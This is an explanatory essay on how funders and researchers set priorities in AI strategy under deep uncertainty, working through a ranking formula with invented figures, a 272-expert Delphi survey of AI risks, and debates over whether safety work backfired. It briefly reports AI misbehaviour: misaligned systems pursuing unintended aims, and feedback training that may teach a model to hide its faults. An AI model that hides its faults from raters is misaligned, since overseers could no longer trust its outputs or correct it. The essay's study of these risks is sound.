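# Ranking AI risks or cultivating a way of working: setting priorities in AI strategy under deep uncertainty

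## The choice between a ranked list and a way of working

AI macrostrategy is the study of which broad uses of resources make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. Suppose a charitable funder has $100 million to give away this year and three groups of applicants. One group studies misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Another works to stop people from using AI to make and release a dangerous pathogen. The third works against concentration of power, the danger that a company, a government or a small faction uses AI to escape the checks imposed by elections, courts and competitors. Each group could spend the whole sum. The central difficulty is that nobody can say with confidence which danger matters most, or which projects would reduce it.

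Real funders face this choice with more money but no more certainty. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grantmaker, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in only part of 2026. It still expects to turn down good proposals to make room for its most important bets. It names staff time, rather than money, as the main limit on its growth, so it must still decide what its staff should work on.

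People set priorities in two broad ways. Some draw up a ranked list, an explicit ordering of problems or projects by how much they deserve the next unit of money, time or attention. Others work from an orientation, a mindset or way of working made up of standing habits, questions and limits that they apply to each decision as it comes up, without ranking the problems first. Which works better depends a good deal on the kind of ignorance the funder faces.

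### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The usual starting point is the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where the spread of outcomes across a group of similar instances is known, by calculation or from past records. A fire insurer, for example, does not know which houses will burn next year but knows roughly how many. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique", so any figure for the odds is an opinion.

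Knight conceded that the distinction makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated case, who turns an opinion into odds and acts on them as on any other odds. The distinction matters when cases can be pooled. An insurer sets one loss against many premiums, and even errors of judgement partly cancel out over many decisions. Our funder can gain something by spreading $100 million over fifty grants, but neither it nor anyone else can spread a bet over many transitions to advanced AI.

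Ordinary uncertainty of Knight's kind still leaves a lot standing. The parties may lack odds and yet agree on what could happen, what would cause it and which outcomes they want. Deep uncertainty takes away some of that agreement too. In the definition of Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, it exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

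- the models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another;
- the probabilities to put on the key variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The definition of deep uncertainty covers disagreement as well as ignorance. A board of five directors faces deep uncertainty if their views all conflict, even if each director is certain.

When a model is wrong, assigning probabilities carefully within it does not correct the errors that result. Most forecasters of Channel Tunnel traffic left out budget airlines and the price cuts ferry operators would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. More accurate probabilities for the variables they did include would not have helped much.

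### Why AI strategy fits the definition

The first difficulty is a lack of precedent. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, notes that researchers in the field often theorise about AI systems and political dynamics that do not exist yet, which makes it hard to check whether their conclusions match reality. Researchers can draw analogies with nuclear weapons or electricity, but the choice of analogy tends to largely determine the conclusion.

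Timelines vary just as much. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts gave widely different estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will arrive, though several noted that forecasts have shortened. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 memo on research priorities, gives a guess of about five years, with a range of something like 1.5 to 15, for the world's capacity for strategic research on AI to reach a hundred times its present level. Different grants make sense at each end of that range. Funding for doctoral training would come too late if the growth took 1.5 years, but might be among the best uses of money if it took 15.

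The dispute over AI timelines is also a dispute about mechanism. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two teams that published rival accounts in April 2025 set out where they agree and disagree. The AI 2027 team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply around the time AI systems automate AI research. The AI as Normal Technology team expects gradual, year-on-year growth like that from earlier technologies. A funder cannot settle this disagreement by adjusting a probability, because the two accounts differ over what drives the change. The evidence is shifting, though, and Coefficient Giving judges that the people who took short timelines seriously look increasingly correct, citing rapid gains in AI capabilities and AI companies' revenue. It also says that it remains uncertain and that most of its work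 would be worth doing even under long timelines.

Similar problems arise in decisions with far less than catastrophe at stake. *AI under great uncertainty* (2021) examines public bodies deciding whether to hand some of their decisions to machine learning. It finds that AI is vaguely defined, that nobody can foresee the outcomes well, and that technology and policy move at different speeds. Still, not every question about AI is deeply uncertain. The funder can find out how many sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, or how many researchers already work on a given safety technique. Such facts narrow the choice, but they do not establish how fast AI will advance or how much a safe world is worth compared with a free one.

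### Three questions that people run together

"Which problem should come first?" can mean at least three things: which problem is worst, which problem the next unit of effort would help most, or how to act when nobody knows the answer to either question.

Suppose an adviser tells the funder that misaligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and AI-assisted biological attack a 3 per cent chance, with equal harm in both cases. Misalignment is then the greater danger. But the adviser also estimates that another $10 million spent on misalignment would lower its risk by 0.02 percentage points, because large grants already support the obvious projects, while the same sum spent on biosecurity would lower the biological risk by 0.05 points. The next $10 million would therefore do two and a half times as much good in biosecurity. The good done by the next unit of effort, given the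 effort already spent, is its marginal value, which the standard ranking formula tries to estimate from a problem's size, tractability and neglectedness.

A second adviser thinks AI will advance slowly and puts the risk from misalignment at half a per cent. She believes would-be attackers lack laboratory skill more than information, so she estimates that the biosecurity project would lower the risk by 0.001 points, a fiftieth of the first adviser's estimate. She would start with concentration of power, because she thinks AI systems already on sale are capable enough to cause it. Averaging the two sets of figures would require weights, and the advisers disagree about those too. Better arithmetic cannot settle this, so the funder needs a rule for acting without an agreed ranking.

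Much of the disagreement between list-makers and their critics arises because they are answering different questions. A ranked list is meant to show where the next unit of effort should go, but readers easily mistake it for a judgment about which danger is worst. A way of working is mainly a guide to acting when the ranking is unknown, so it seems evasive to anyone who wanted to know where to spend the next million.

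A serious reason to rank projects is that the best may be far more effective than mediocre ones. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* estimates that the best AI interventions have more than 100 times the expected effectiveness of the median one. If so, $1 million spent on the best intervention would do more good than $100 million spent on a median one, and a funder who doesn't compare them might lose nearly all the good its money could do. No one has measured this difference, however, and any ranking may be wrong. 80,000 Hours, which publishes rankings of world problems, says its own order is probably not the best possible because it depends on judgement calls about deeply uncertain questions.

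The case for an orientation begins with that admission. One current example is integral altruism, a small network that grew up alongside effective altruism, the movement that tries to find where resources do the most good by explicitly comparing options. *Some principles for integral altruism* addresses people who "take radical uncertainty seriously", and in the discussion under *What is integral altruism?* a proponent argues that the best frame, tool or action depends on the person and the problem. An orientation can also be a much stricter rule that excludes some plans without ranking the rest. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which national strategies are permissible, and that governments should weigh their other interests only within that limit.

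Suppose a fourth applicant asks our funder for money to protect AI companies' software from theft. A funder with a list would check where the project falls on it, while one who relies on a way of working might ask what they would learn from the grant, whether anyone could undo the result, and who would gain control if the project worked. In practice the two approaches mix, because a funder with a list needs habits for deciding when to revise it, and a funder without one still has to prefer one applicant when three apply and there is money for only one.

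### What "AI going well" could mean

People want different results, or at least prioritize them differently, though the argument so far has assumed that everyone wants the same one. 80,000 Hours notes that society has no concrete picture of a great future and no agreed way to assess how good an outcome is. The goals under consideration include survival, a fair distribution of power, good values, and the ability to correct mistakes.

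Survival has the widest support as a goal, but some researchers think it leaves too much out. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* presents a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill that treats improving the futures in which humanity survives as a complement to preventing near-term catastrophe. On this view, a world could escape extinction and still fall far short of its potential, for instance because the people in charge held poor values. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that to enjoy the benefits of AI, people must keep meaningful agency alongside AI systems, and rival powers must stay stable enough to build such an arrangement. Other researchers emphasize the ability to correct mistakes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting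 Stability*, want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options as possible.

These targets can conflict. Putting all advanced AI under one tightly guarded national project might keep dangerous biological knowledge from attackers, but it would give whoever runs the project enormous power. Publishing powerful models for anyone to download spreads that power more widely, along with the dangerous knowledge. Building today's best values firmly into AI systems makes it harder for a future tyrant to change them, but also harder for a future generation to correct the flaws it has found in them.

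Choosing the ability to correct mistakes as the target is less neutral than it looks, even though it seems to keep the other targets within reach. Somebody has to hold the power to correct, which reopens the question of fair distribution. Keeping the future open also leaves room for bad outcomes, and a person confident that certain values are right will see little merit in leaving them up for revision. The funder's three applicants rank differently under each target, so a ranking is incomplete without its target.

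### Who has to decide

The funder is one of four kinds of decision-maker, and each controls different things. A funder decides how much to give, to whom and for how long, and which good proposals to refuse. Money is easy to divide, so a funder can hedge. Coefficient Giving has one team planning in case transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other teams, organised by theme, hedge across timelines.

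An AI developer decides what to build, how thoroughly to test it, when to release it and how much computing power and staff time to give to safety. Many of these decisions are hard to make by degrees, since a company either releases a model or holds it back. Rivals also put pressure on the timing, and RAND's model of an AI race suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until the parties design ways to coordinate.

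Governments write the rules for the other three, buy and use AI themselves, and deal with other states. Forethought recommends that they buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The question of whose good counts is most acute for governments. National leaders owe special protection to their own citizens, but Cibralic argues that transformative AI also creates duties to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality.

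80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people work full-time on AI macrostrategy and recommends a portfolio of efforts across the field. An individual researcher has only one career and can work on only a small part of that portfolio. Two researchers who accept the same ranking may therefore be right to choose different problems, because one has trained in biology and the other in law, or because a colleague is already working on the top-ranked topic. A short trial may be more useful to an individual than a refined ranking, and 80,000 Hours suggests picking a research question and spending ten or twenty hours trying to make progress on it.

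## How a ranking of AI risks is made

Most ranked lists of problems rest on three estimates: how much is at stake, what extra effort would achieve, and how much effort people have already made. 80,000 Hours calls these scale, solvability and neglectedness, and describes them in words. Other writers call the first two importance and tractability. Under one assumption about how progress slows down, the three estimates combine into a single number.

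### The formula

Returns are assumed to be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort solves the same additional share of a problem. Raising total spending from $50 million to $100 million then achieves as much as raising it from $100 million to $200 million. The reasoning is that people choose the cheap and promising projects first, so later money achieves less.

Let S be what is at stake in a problem, T the share of it that a doubling of effort would solve, and R the effort so far. With logarithmic returns the share solved equals T × log₂ R plus a constant. Its rate of increase is T / (R × ln 2), and multiplying by S gives the marginal value:

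marginal value = S × T / (R × ln 2)

The factor ln 2, about 0.69, is the same for every problem, so problems can be ranked by S × T / R alone. This expression can also be understood without calculus. The next doubling of effort costs R and does S × T of good, so S × T / R is the good done per unit of money over that doubling.

The following figures for our funder are invented. S is on a common scale of harm, and R is in millions of dollars.

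| Problem | S | T | R | S × T / R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 6 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.030 |
| Biological attack | 3 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.012 |
| Misalignment | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.010 |

Misalignment ranks last, although it has the most at stake, because $100 million of earlier work has used up many of the good projects. Concentration of power ranks first because so few people have worked on it that doubling the effort would cost just $10 million. That outweighs its being the hardest of the three to make progress on, with a doubling of effort solving only a twentieth of the problem.

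This order holds only for the next unit of money. Suppose the funder spends its $100 million by always giving the next dollar to the problem with the highest score. The first $15 million goes to concentration of power, which brings effort there to $25 million and lowers its score to 0.012, level with biological attack. The next $15 million, split into $10 million for biological attack and $5 million for concentration of power, brings all three scores to 0.010. The funder then spreads the remaining $70 million over all three problems. In total, misalignment gets about $37 million, biological attack $32 million and concentration of power $31 million. The split is nearly equal, and concentration of power gets the least despite ranking first. Giving it the whole sum would have done about 30 per cent less good.

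The formula is least reliable for very new fields. When R is close to zero, the first dollar seems almost infinitely valuable, but a new field may achieve nothing until a few people have trained in it and worked out what to study. Some projects are also useful only above a certain size. For example, a disease-monitoring network that covers one city will miss most outbreaks.

R also depends on what one counts. 80,000 Hours puts funding for preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year. Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, counts $1 billion of philanthropic money for pandemic prevention, but puts total spending on reducing the chance of the worst pandemics at "probably under $10 billion". A funder who counts only philanthropy could therefore get a score up to ten times as high as one who counts all spending. This choice affects the comparison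 with climate change even more, since on Todd's figures climate receives six to ten times as much philanthropic money as pandemic prevention, but at least 160 times as much money overall.

### How errors change the order

Suppose that the true value of each S, T and R in the invented example has a 90 per cent chance of lying between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the ratio between the true value and the estimate follows a bell curve. A factor of three is a modest allowance, given that the funder's two advisers differed by a factor of fifty over a single biosecurity project.

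With errors of this size, concentration of power ranks above misalignment in only about 75 per cent of random draws, although its score is three times as high. Biological attack ranks above misalignment in about 54 per cent, and concentration of power ranks first of the three in about 60 per cent. The order is this fragile because each score is the product of three uncertain numbers, so comparing two scores involves six.

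For the top item to beat the bottom one in 95 per cent of draws, the funder would need to estimate each factor to within about 1.6 times its true value. To be as sure about the order of the bottom two, it would need to estimate each factor to within about 8 per cent, which nobody can hope for in this subject. With threefold errors, one problem has to score about 15 times as high as another before the funder can be 95 per cent sure that the first belongs above the second.

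Errors that affect all the problems in the same way do less damage to the ranking. If AI advances faster than the funder expects, the stakes may rise in similar proportion for all three problems, and their order would stay the same.

Following a list that is often wrong can also be worthwhile. As long as the estimates do not favour one problem over another, money spent on concentration of power does three times as much good on average as money spent on misalignment, because the same spread of error applies to both. The funder accepts a one-in-four chance of picking the worse problem in exchange for that higher average.

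### What 272 experts ranked

A funder that distrusts its own figures might consult a panel of experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. The core team works at the research group MIT FutureTech and at the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and the number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

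For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). "Substantial" harm, the middle level, meant, for example, 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

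The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining these figures into one. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent would imply an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, but one event could fall into several categories. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities"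 and "weapons and cyberattacks".

The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
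| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The first three risks have the same score to two decimal places, and the first and fifth differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap so much that a true value of 17 or 18 per cent would fall within all five. The panel has identified a leading group, but its results give little reason to rank any member of that group above another.

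Mean severity can also hide the chance of a catastrophe, because it treats the steps on the scale as equal even though the middle level stops at 99 deaths and the next one runs to a million. For example, a risk equally likely to cause substantial or severe harm would score 3.5, and so would a risk with a five-in-eight chance of catastrophe and otherwise negligible harm. The effect also appears in the panel's results. The panel gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, well above the figure for false information, but misalignment is not among the top five for mean severity.

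The ranking changes again when the experts assume pragmatic mitigations. Competitive dynamics, the danger that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems, falls from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent. Environmental harm, which is outside the top five under business as usual, stays at 12 per cent, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons. Inequality and unemployment stays at 11 per cent.

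Saeri and colleagues warn that these falls could have causes other than tractability. Mitigations for some risks may already be under way, and a risk that starts high has more room to fall. The researchers also deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

In a separate question, every expert saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most, which gave yet another order. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern. The risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th for concern but 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside an expert's own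 field may have stood out more in this question, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not measure.

### Severity is not priority

The panel estimated something like S in the formula, but not T or R. Saeri and colleagues say in their limitations section that they did not ask how tractable each risk is or which mitigations would work, so their ordering reflects perceived danger and not the costs and benefits of mitigation. They add that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may call for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix.

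MIT's business school presented the results under the headline *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, although the panel had rated severity, not urgency. The severity scores are so close that differences in tractability and neglectedness, which the panel did not consider, would determine most of the order of priority.

The limitations section gives other reasons to doubt the numbers. The panellists are specialists in AI risk with no tested record as forecasters, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and each panellist rated only the risks closest to their own work. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but their threshold for a catastrophe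 was about 800 million deaths, while the panel's was one million. The difference between the estimates therefore does not show that the panel was wrong. Saeri and colleagues say their figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms.

Typical scores cluster around "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, which is the part of the scale that matters most here and the part they agreed on least. They diverged especially over risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. Some outcomes also fitted the scale badly. The researchers note that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, yet both death tolls counted as level 5. The scale does not cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers left AI welfare out of the main results and caution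 against taking its low scores to mean that it is unimportant.

### Two other ways of sorting

The 80,000 Hours list comes closer to what the formula measures, because it is meant to show where one more person would do the most good. The version that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January began with power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. Newer topics, such as the moral status of digital minds, came further down, followed by great-power war, factory farming, global health and climate change.

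The two rankings agree about power concentration but differ on much else. 80,000 Hours puts misaligned AI first, while the Delphi panel left it out of the top five for severity. The panel ranked false information fifth, but it has no entry of its own among 80,000 Hours' main problems. Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. The panel looked five years ahead, whereas 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations. The top level of the panel's scale is "catastrophic", so human extinction counts the same as a disaster that kills two million people. 80,000 Hours treats extinction as far worse, and it also ranks a problem higher when few people work on it.

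The career adviser acknowledges that its ranking depends on its values. It says that if readers reject its views on transformative AI, extreme risks, future generations and uncertain bets, AI stands out less, while factory farming and global health move up. If they also give no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. But a reader who cares only about people alive today and expects human-level AI by 2030 would plausibly still put AI and pandemics at the top.

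World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report dated November that brings together Chinese companies and universities with researchers from other countries, sorts risks without ranking them. It places each situation on two dimensions. Urgency depends on how often the harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The result is four kinds of response:

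- Urgent but local harm, such as a wave of similar scams, calls for rapid containment.
- Widespread harm that builds up slowly, such as changes in employment, calls for long-term monitoring and early adjustment.
- Urgent harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse calls for testing before deployment, with means of shutting the system down or handing control back to people.
- Harm that is neither urgent nor far-reaching calls for routine management and periodic review.

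This scheme may be more useful to a regulator than a numbered list, because it matches each case to a kind of action and lets a risk move from one group to another as AI spreads. It is less useful to our funder, mainly because it gives no guidance on how to divide money between containing fraud today and testing for dangerous capabilities that might cause a disaster later. The World Internet Conference also sets no numerical thresholds and leaves out military uses.

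### The case for making a list

The strongest reason to compare options is still that a few may do far more good than the rest, a pattern known as a heavy tail. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* illustrates this with data on how much ill health different treatments prevent per dollar. The best treatments in the sample were about 10 times as cost-effective as the average and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. For the same money, antiviral therapy prevented more than ten times as much ill health as treating an AIDS-related cancer, and stopping transmission of HIV during pregnancy was four times as cost-effective as antiviral therapy.

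If AI projects vary like this, choosing the right project matters more than working hard on it. 80,000 Hours goes further and compares whole problems, estimating that extra work on the most pressing ones is 100 to 1,000 times as valuable in expectation as extra work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries.

A heavy tail also makes a rough ranking more reliable. With the threefold errors used earlier, a problem that scores ten times as high as another does belong above it in about 92 per cent of draws, rising to over 99 per cent when the gap is a hundredfold. Crude estimates can't order problems with similar scores, but a funder can use them to avoid options that are a hundred times worse.

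It is less clear how far this helps with AI risks. The health figures are based on randomised trials, and nobody can run a randomised trial of ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. The claim about whole problems compares the top of the list with ordinary causes, not one AI risk with another. A funder choosing between misalignment, biological attack and concentration of power has already discarded most of the poor options, and the remaining differences could be small. The largest differences in impact may also come from something other than the choice of problem. 80,000 Hours says a person may have 100 times the impact in a role that suits them better, which can make it right to work on a lower-ranked problem.

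Even without heavy tails, lists are useful because writing down S, T and R forces people to show where they disagree. The funder's second adviser, for example, could accept S and R for biological attack but object that T is far too high, because she doubts attackers' laboratory skill. The two can then use evidence to argue about T. A critic has much less to examine when a funder chooses biosecurity on intuition alone.

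In 2016, 80,000 Hours rated risks from AI as a focus area over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*. Readers could take a quiz to see how the results changed with their own assumptions. 80,000 Hours has kept revising its list since. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the AI entry had mainly concerned misaligned systems, and that 80,000 Hours added other AI problems as the technology advanced.

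A list can also keep a funder from setting priorities by what is in the news. Todd says that he and his colleagues first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, six years before COVID-19, when the subject attracted little attention. This is weak evidence, because it is a single success reported by the list-makers themselves, but news coverage can mislead a funder. The World Internet Conference cites a database in which AI incidents and hazards rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The entries come from media reports, so the rise partly reflects coverage, and a funder who followed such counts would give most to the harms that journalists find easiest to cover. Catastrophes that have not happened yet would hardly appear in the counts.

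This protection has to be maintained. 80,000 Hours has concentrated on advanced AI since April 2025 and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems. It warns that its views on those problems are unlikely to stay current, so the lower part of its list deserves less trust than the top.

### False precision

Critics object that ranking makes guesses look like measurements. A score of 0.012 seems to rank above 0.010, and a mean severity of 3.49 above 3.47, although a small change in the estimates would erase either difference. Once the figures are in a table, readers tend to remember the order without the margins of error.

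Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not tested frequencies. They use 10 per cent only as a reference point, and they note that small changes in the wording of the scale could move a risk above or below it. They asked experts to pick their top three concerns rather than rank all 24 risks. A full ranking would have been noisy at the lower end, and people who tried out the survey found it artificial to rank anything beyond the first few.

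A ranking of many rough estimates also tends to put an overestimated option first. This happened in the health data, where mistakes in the original analysis exaggerated the effectiveness of the top result. After the correction, the best treatments were still at the top and much better than average, but by a smaller margin than first estimated. We have no comparable way to catch such a mistake in a ranking of AI risks.

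80,000 Hours replies that people who refuse to compare problems still prioritise, but do so "without thinking much about it". This is correct but incomplete. If our funder decides that ranking is impossible and supports applicants in the order they apply, it favours those who write quickly. Renewing last year's grants would favour whatever seemed important last year. Either way, the funder gives out the $100 million without anyone having to defend the result.

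The reply shows that a funder cannot stay neutral, but it does not show that a numbered list is the best way to compare problems. 80,000 Hours claims only that careful thought produces educated guesses that do better than random choice. That claim supports a rougher list, which sorts problems into broad bands and ranks them only where the gaps are large compared with the likely errors. On the invented figures, all three of the funder's problems would share a band, because the widest gap between them is threefold and a gap of about fifteenfold would be needed to separate them. The funder would then choose between them on other grounds, such as the quality of the applicants or its own staff's knowledge. A proposal that scored a hundred times lower would fall into a lower band, and the funder could turn it down with some confidence.

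Wider bands allow for errors in the size of T but not in its sign. Lognormal errors can bring T close to zero but never below it, so extra effort helps at least slightly in every draw in the example.

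## Why it is hard to know what would make AI go well

Real projects can make things worse, unlike the extra effort in the funder's invented figures. A campaign about the dangers of misaligned AI might get researchers and lawmakers to work on the problem, or it might convince a rich reader that AI is the technology to own. A funder who can't tell which effect is larger faces sign uncertainty, meaning they don't know whether an action helps or harms on balance.

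Two other obstacles make it hard to tell whether an action would make AI go better or worse. Someone may notice a fact that reverses a conclusion everyone had accepted. There may also be important outcomes that nobody has thought of, a condition philosophers call unawareness.

### The arithmetic of sign

Suppose an action helps by an amount m with probability p, and otherwise harms by the same amount. Its expected value is

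p × m − (1 − p) × m = (2p − 1)m

At p = 0.55 this comes to 0.1m, a tenth of the action's value if it were certain to help. The funder's first adviser estimated that spending $10 million on misalignment would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. If the grant has a 55 per cent chance of doing that and a 45 per cent chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the expected reduction falls to 0.002 points.

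A project's possible harm may also be larger than its possible benefit. If failure would do three times as much harm as success would do good, the project needs more than a 75 per cent chance of success to be worth funding.

Suppose the funder can't give a single figure for p and can say only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected value then ranges from −0.2m to 0.4m. For the misalignment grant, the expected effect is somewhere between raising the risk by 0.004 points and lowering it by 0.008. The funder can still make some comparisons. On the first adviser's estimate, a biosecurity project of the same cost lowers the risk by 0.05 points, which is better than the misalignment grant at every value of p in the range. On the second adviser's estimate of 0.001 points, the biosecurity project is better at some values of p and worse at others, so the funder can't rank the two.

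The funder would also need a reason to use the middle of the range, 0.55, because the evidence behind the range doesn't support that value over any other in it.

### Considerations that reverse a conclusion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that would overturn a conclusion about what to do, rather than only adjust it. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, offered a possible clear case from animal welfare in *AMA*, a question session from July 2026. Campaigns that ask people to eat less beef can increase the number of animals on farms, because some people eat more chicken instead and one cow yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens. He guesses that many people who care about animals thought such campaigns clearly good before they noticed this problem and clearly bad afterwards.

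In the formula, a discovery like this might lower p from 0.7 to 0.3, which changes the action's value from 0.4m to −0.4m. A finding can also reverse a decision just by shrinking a benefit. Suppose a project worth 10 units draws in staff who would otherwise have done work worth 9, for a net gain of 1. If the project turns out to be worth only 8, funding it causes a net loss of 1, even though the project still does good.

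A conclusion can also be reversed more than once. Faster technological progress has long seemed good because it brings wealth and medicine. It looks worse if its main effect is to speed up AI and leave less time to learn how to control it. It looks better again if advanced AI would soon protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics. People who stop after any one of these steps can't know whether another step would reverse their conclusion.

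### Has AI safety work backfired?

People in the field disagree about whether their past work did more good than harm. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought warnings about powerful AI to a wide public. Elon Musk recommended it and, in December 2015, helped found OpenAI, whose stated aim was to make advanced AI benefit everyone. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Critics conclude that the warnings helped create the companies now racing each other. Some also worry that language models pick up bad behaviour from the many stories about rebellious AI in their training data.

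Defenders reply that others would have built the technology anyway. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and in 2015 Sam Altman told Musk, in emails that became public through litigation, that if AI was going to happen regardless, someone other than Google should get there first. Without the warnings, the leading developer might have had few safety researchers and little public scrutiny.

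Suppose, to use invented figures, that without the warnings the world would have had 20 years to prepare and 100 safety researchers, or 2,000 researcher-years. With the warnings, it has 12 years and 500 researchers, or 6,000 researcher-years. If preparation is mainly research, the warnings helped. If it is mainly passing laws and negotiating treaties, which take years however many people work on them, losing eight years could matter more. To settle their disagreement, the two sides therefore need to know how much sooner AI arrived because of the warnings, and whether safety staff have changed what companies build and release. Founders' letters and investors' records offer some evidence on the first question, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings.

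Even if the warnings did backfire, people disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen it. A questioner in *AMA* pointed out that Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and recalled hearing in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, did more harm than good for this reason. The questioner thought this looked like a known risk that people had misjudged. DiGiovanni answered that people knew of the danger only in general terms and gave it too little weight because they hadn't pictured the chain of events that would lead to it. The difference matters to our funder because more careful estimates can correct a misjudged risk but can't include one that nobody has described.

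The effects of training from human feedback are easier to measure. People pick the better of two answers from an AI model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety research, because it let people teach a system goals that they couldn't write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method and released it later that year.

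The case against this research is that it helped turn language models into a mass product, which attracted investment and intensified competition. The method also rewards answers that please people, so a model may learn to hide its faults. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper, has since argued that cruder methods, such as training on examples of good answers, would have made models nearly as usable, so the research sped things up only a little. He also thinks researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder problems of supervision. If his first point is right, however, the research also did less good, since the cruder methods would have made models easier to direct too.

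A developer could settle part of this dispute by training the same model with and without human feedback, then measuring how much more useful and how much easier to direct the feedback makes it. The experiment would not show how much investment would have come without ChatGPT, or whether training on human feedback still works for systems whose answers people can no longer judge.

A dispute about suffering is harder to settle, because the two sides may want to prevent different things. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, asks whether safety work might increase the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI that wiped out humanity and had no interest in consciousness might leave nobody to suffer, whereas if safety work prevented that extinction, some people or AI systems might go on to cause great suffering.

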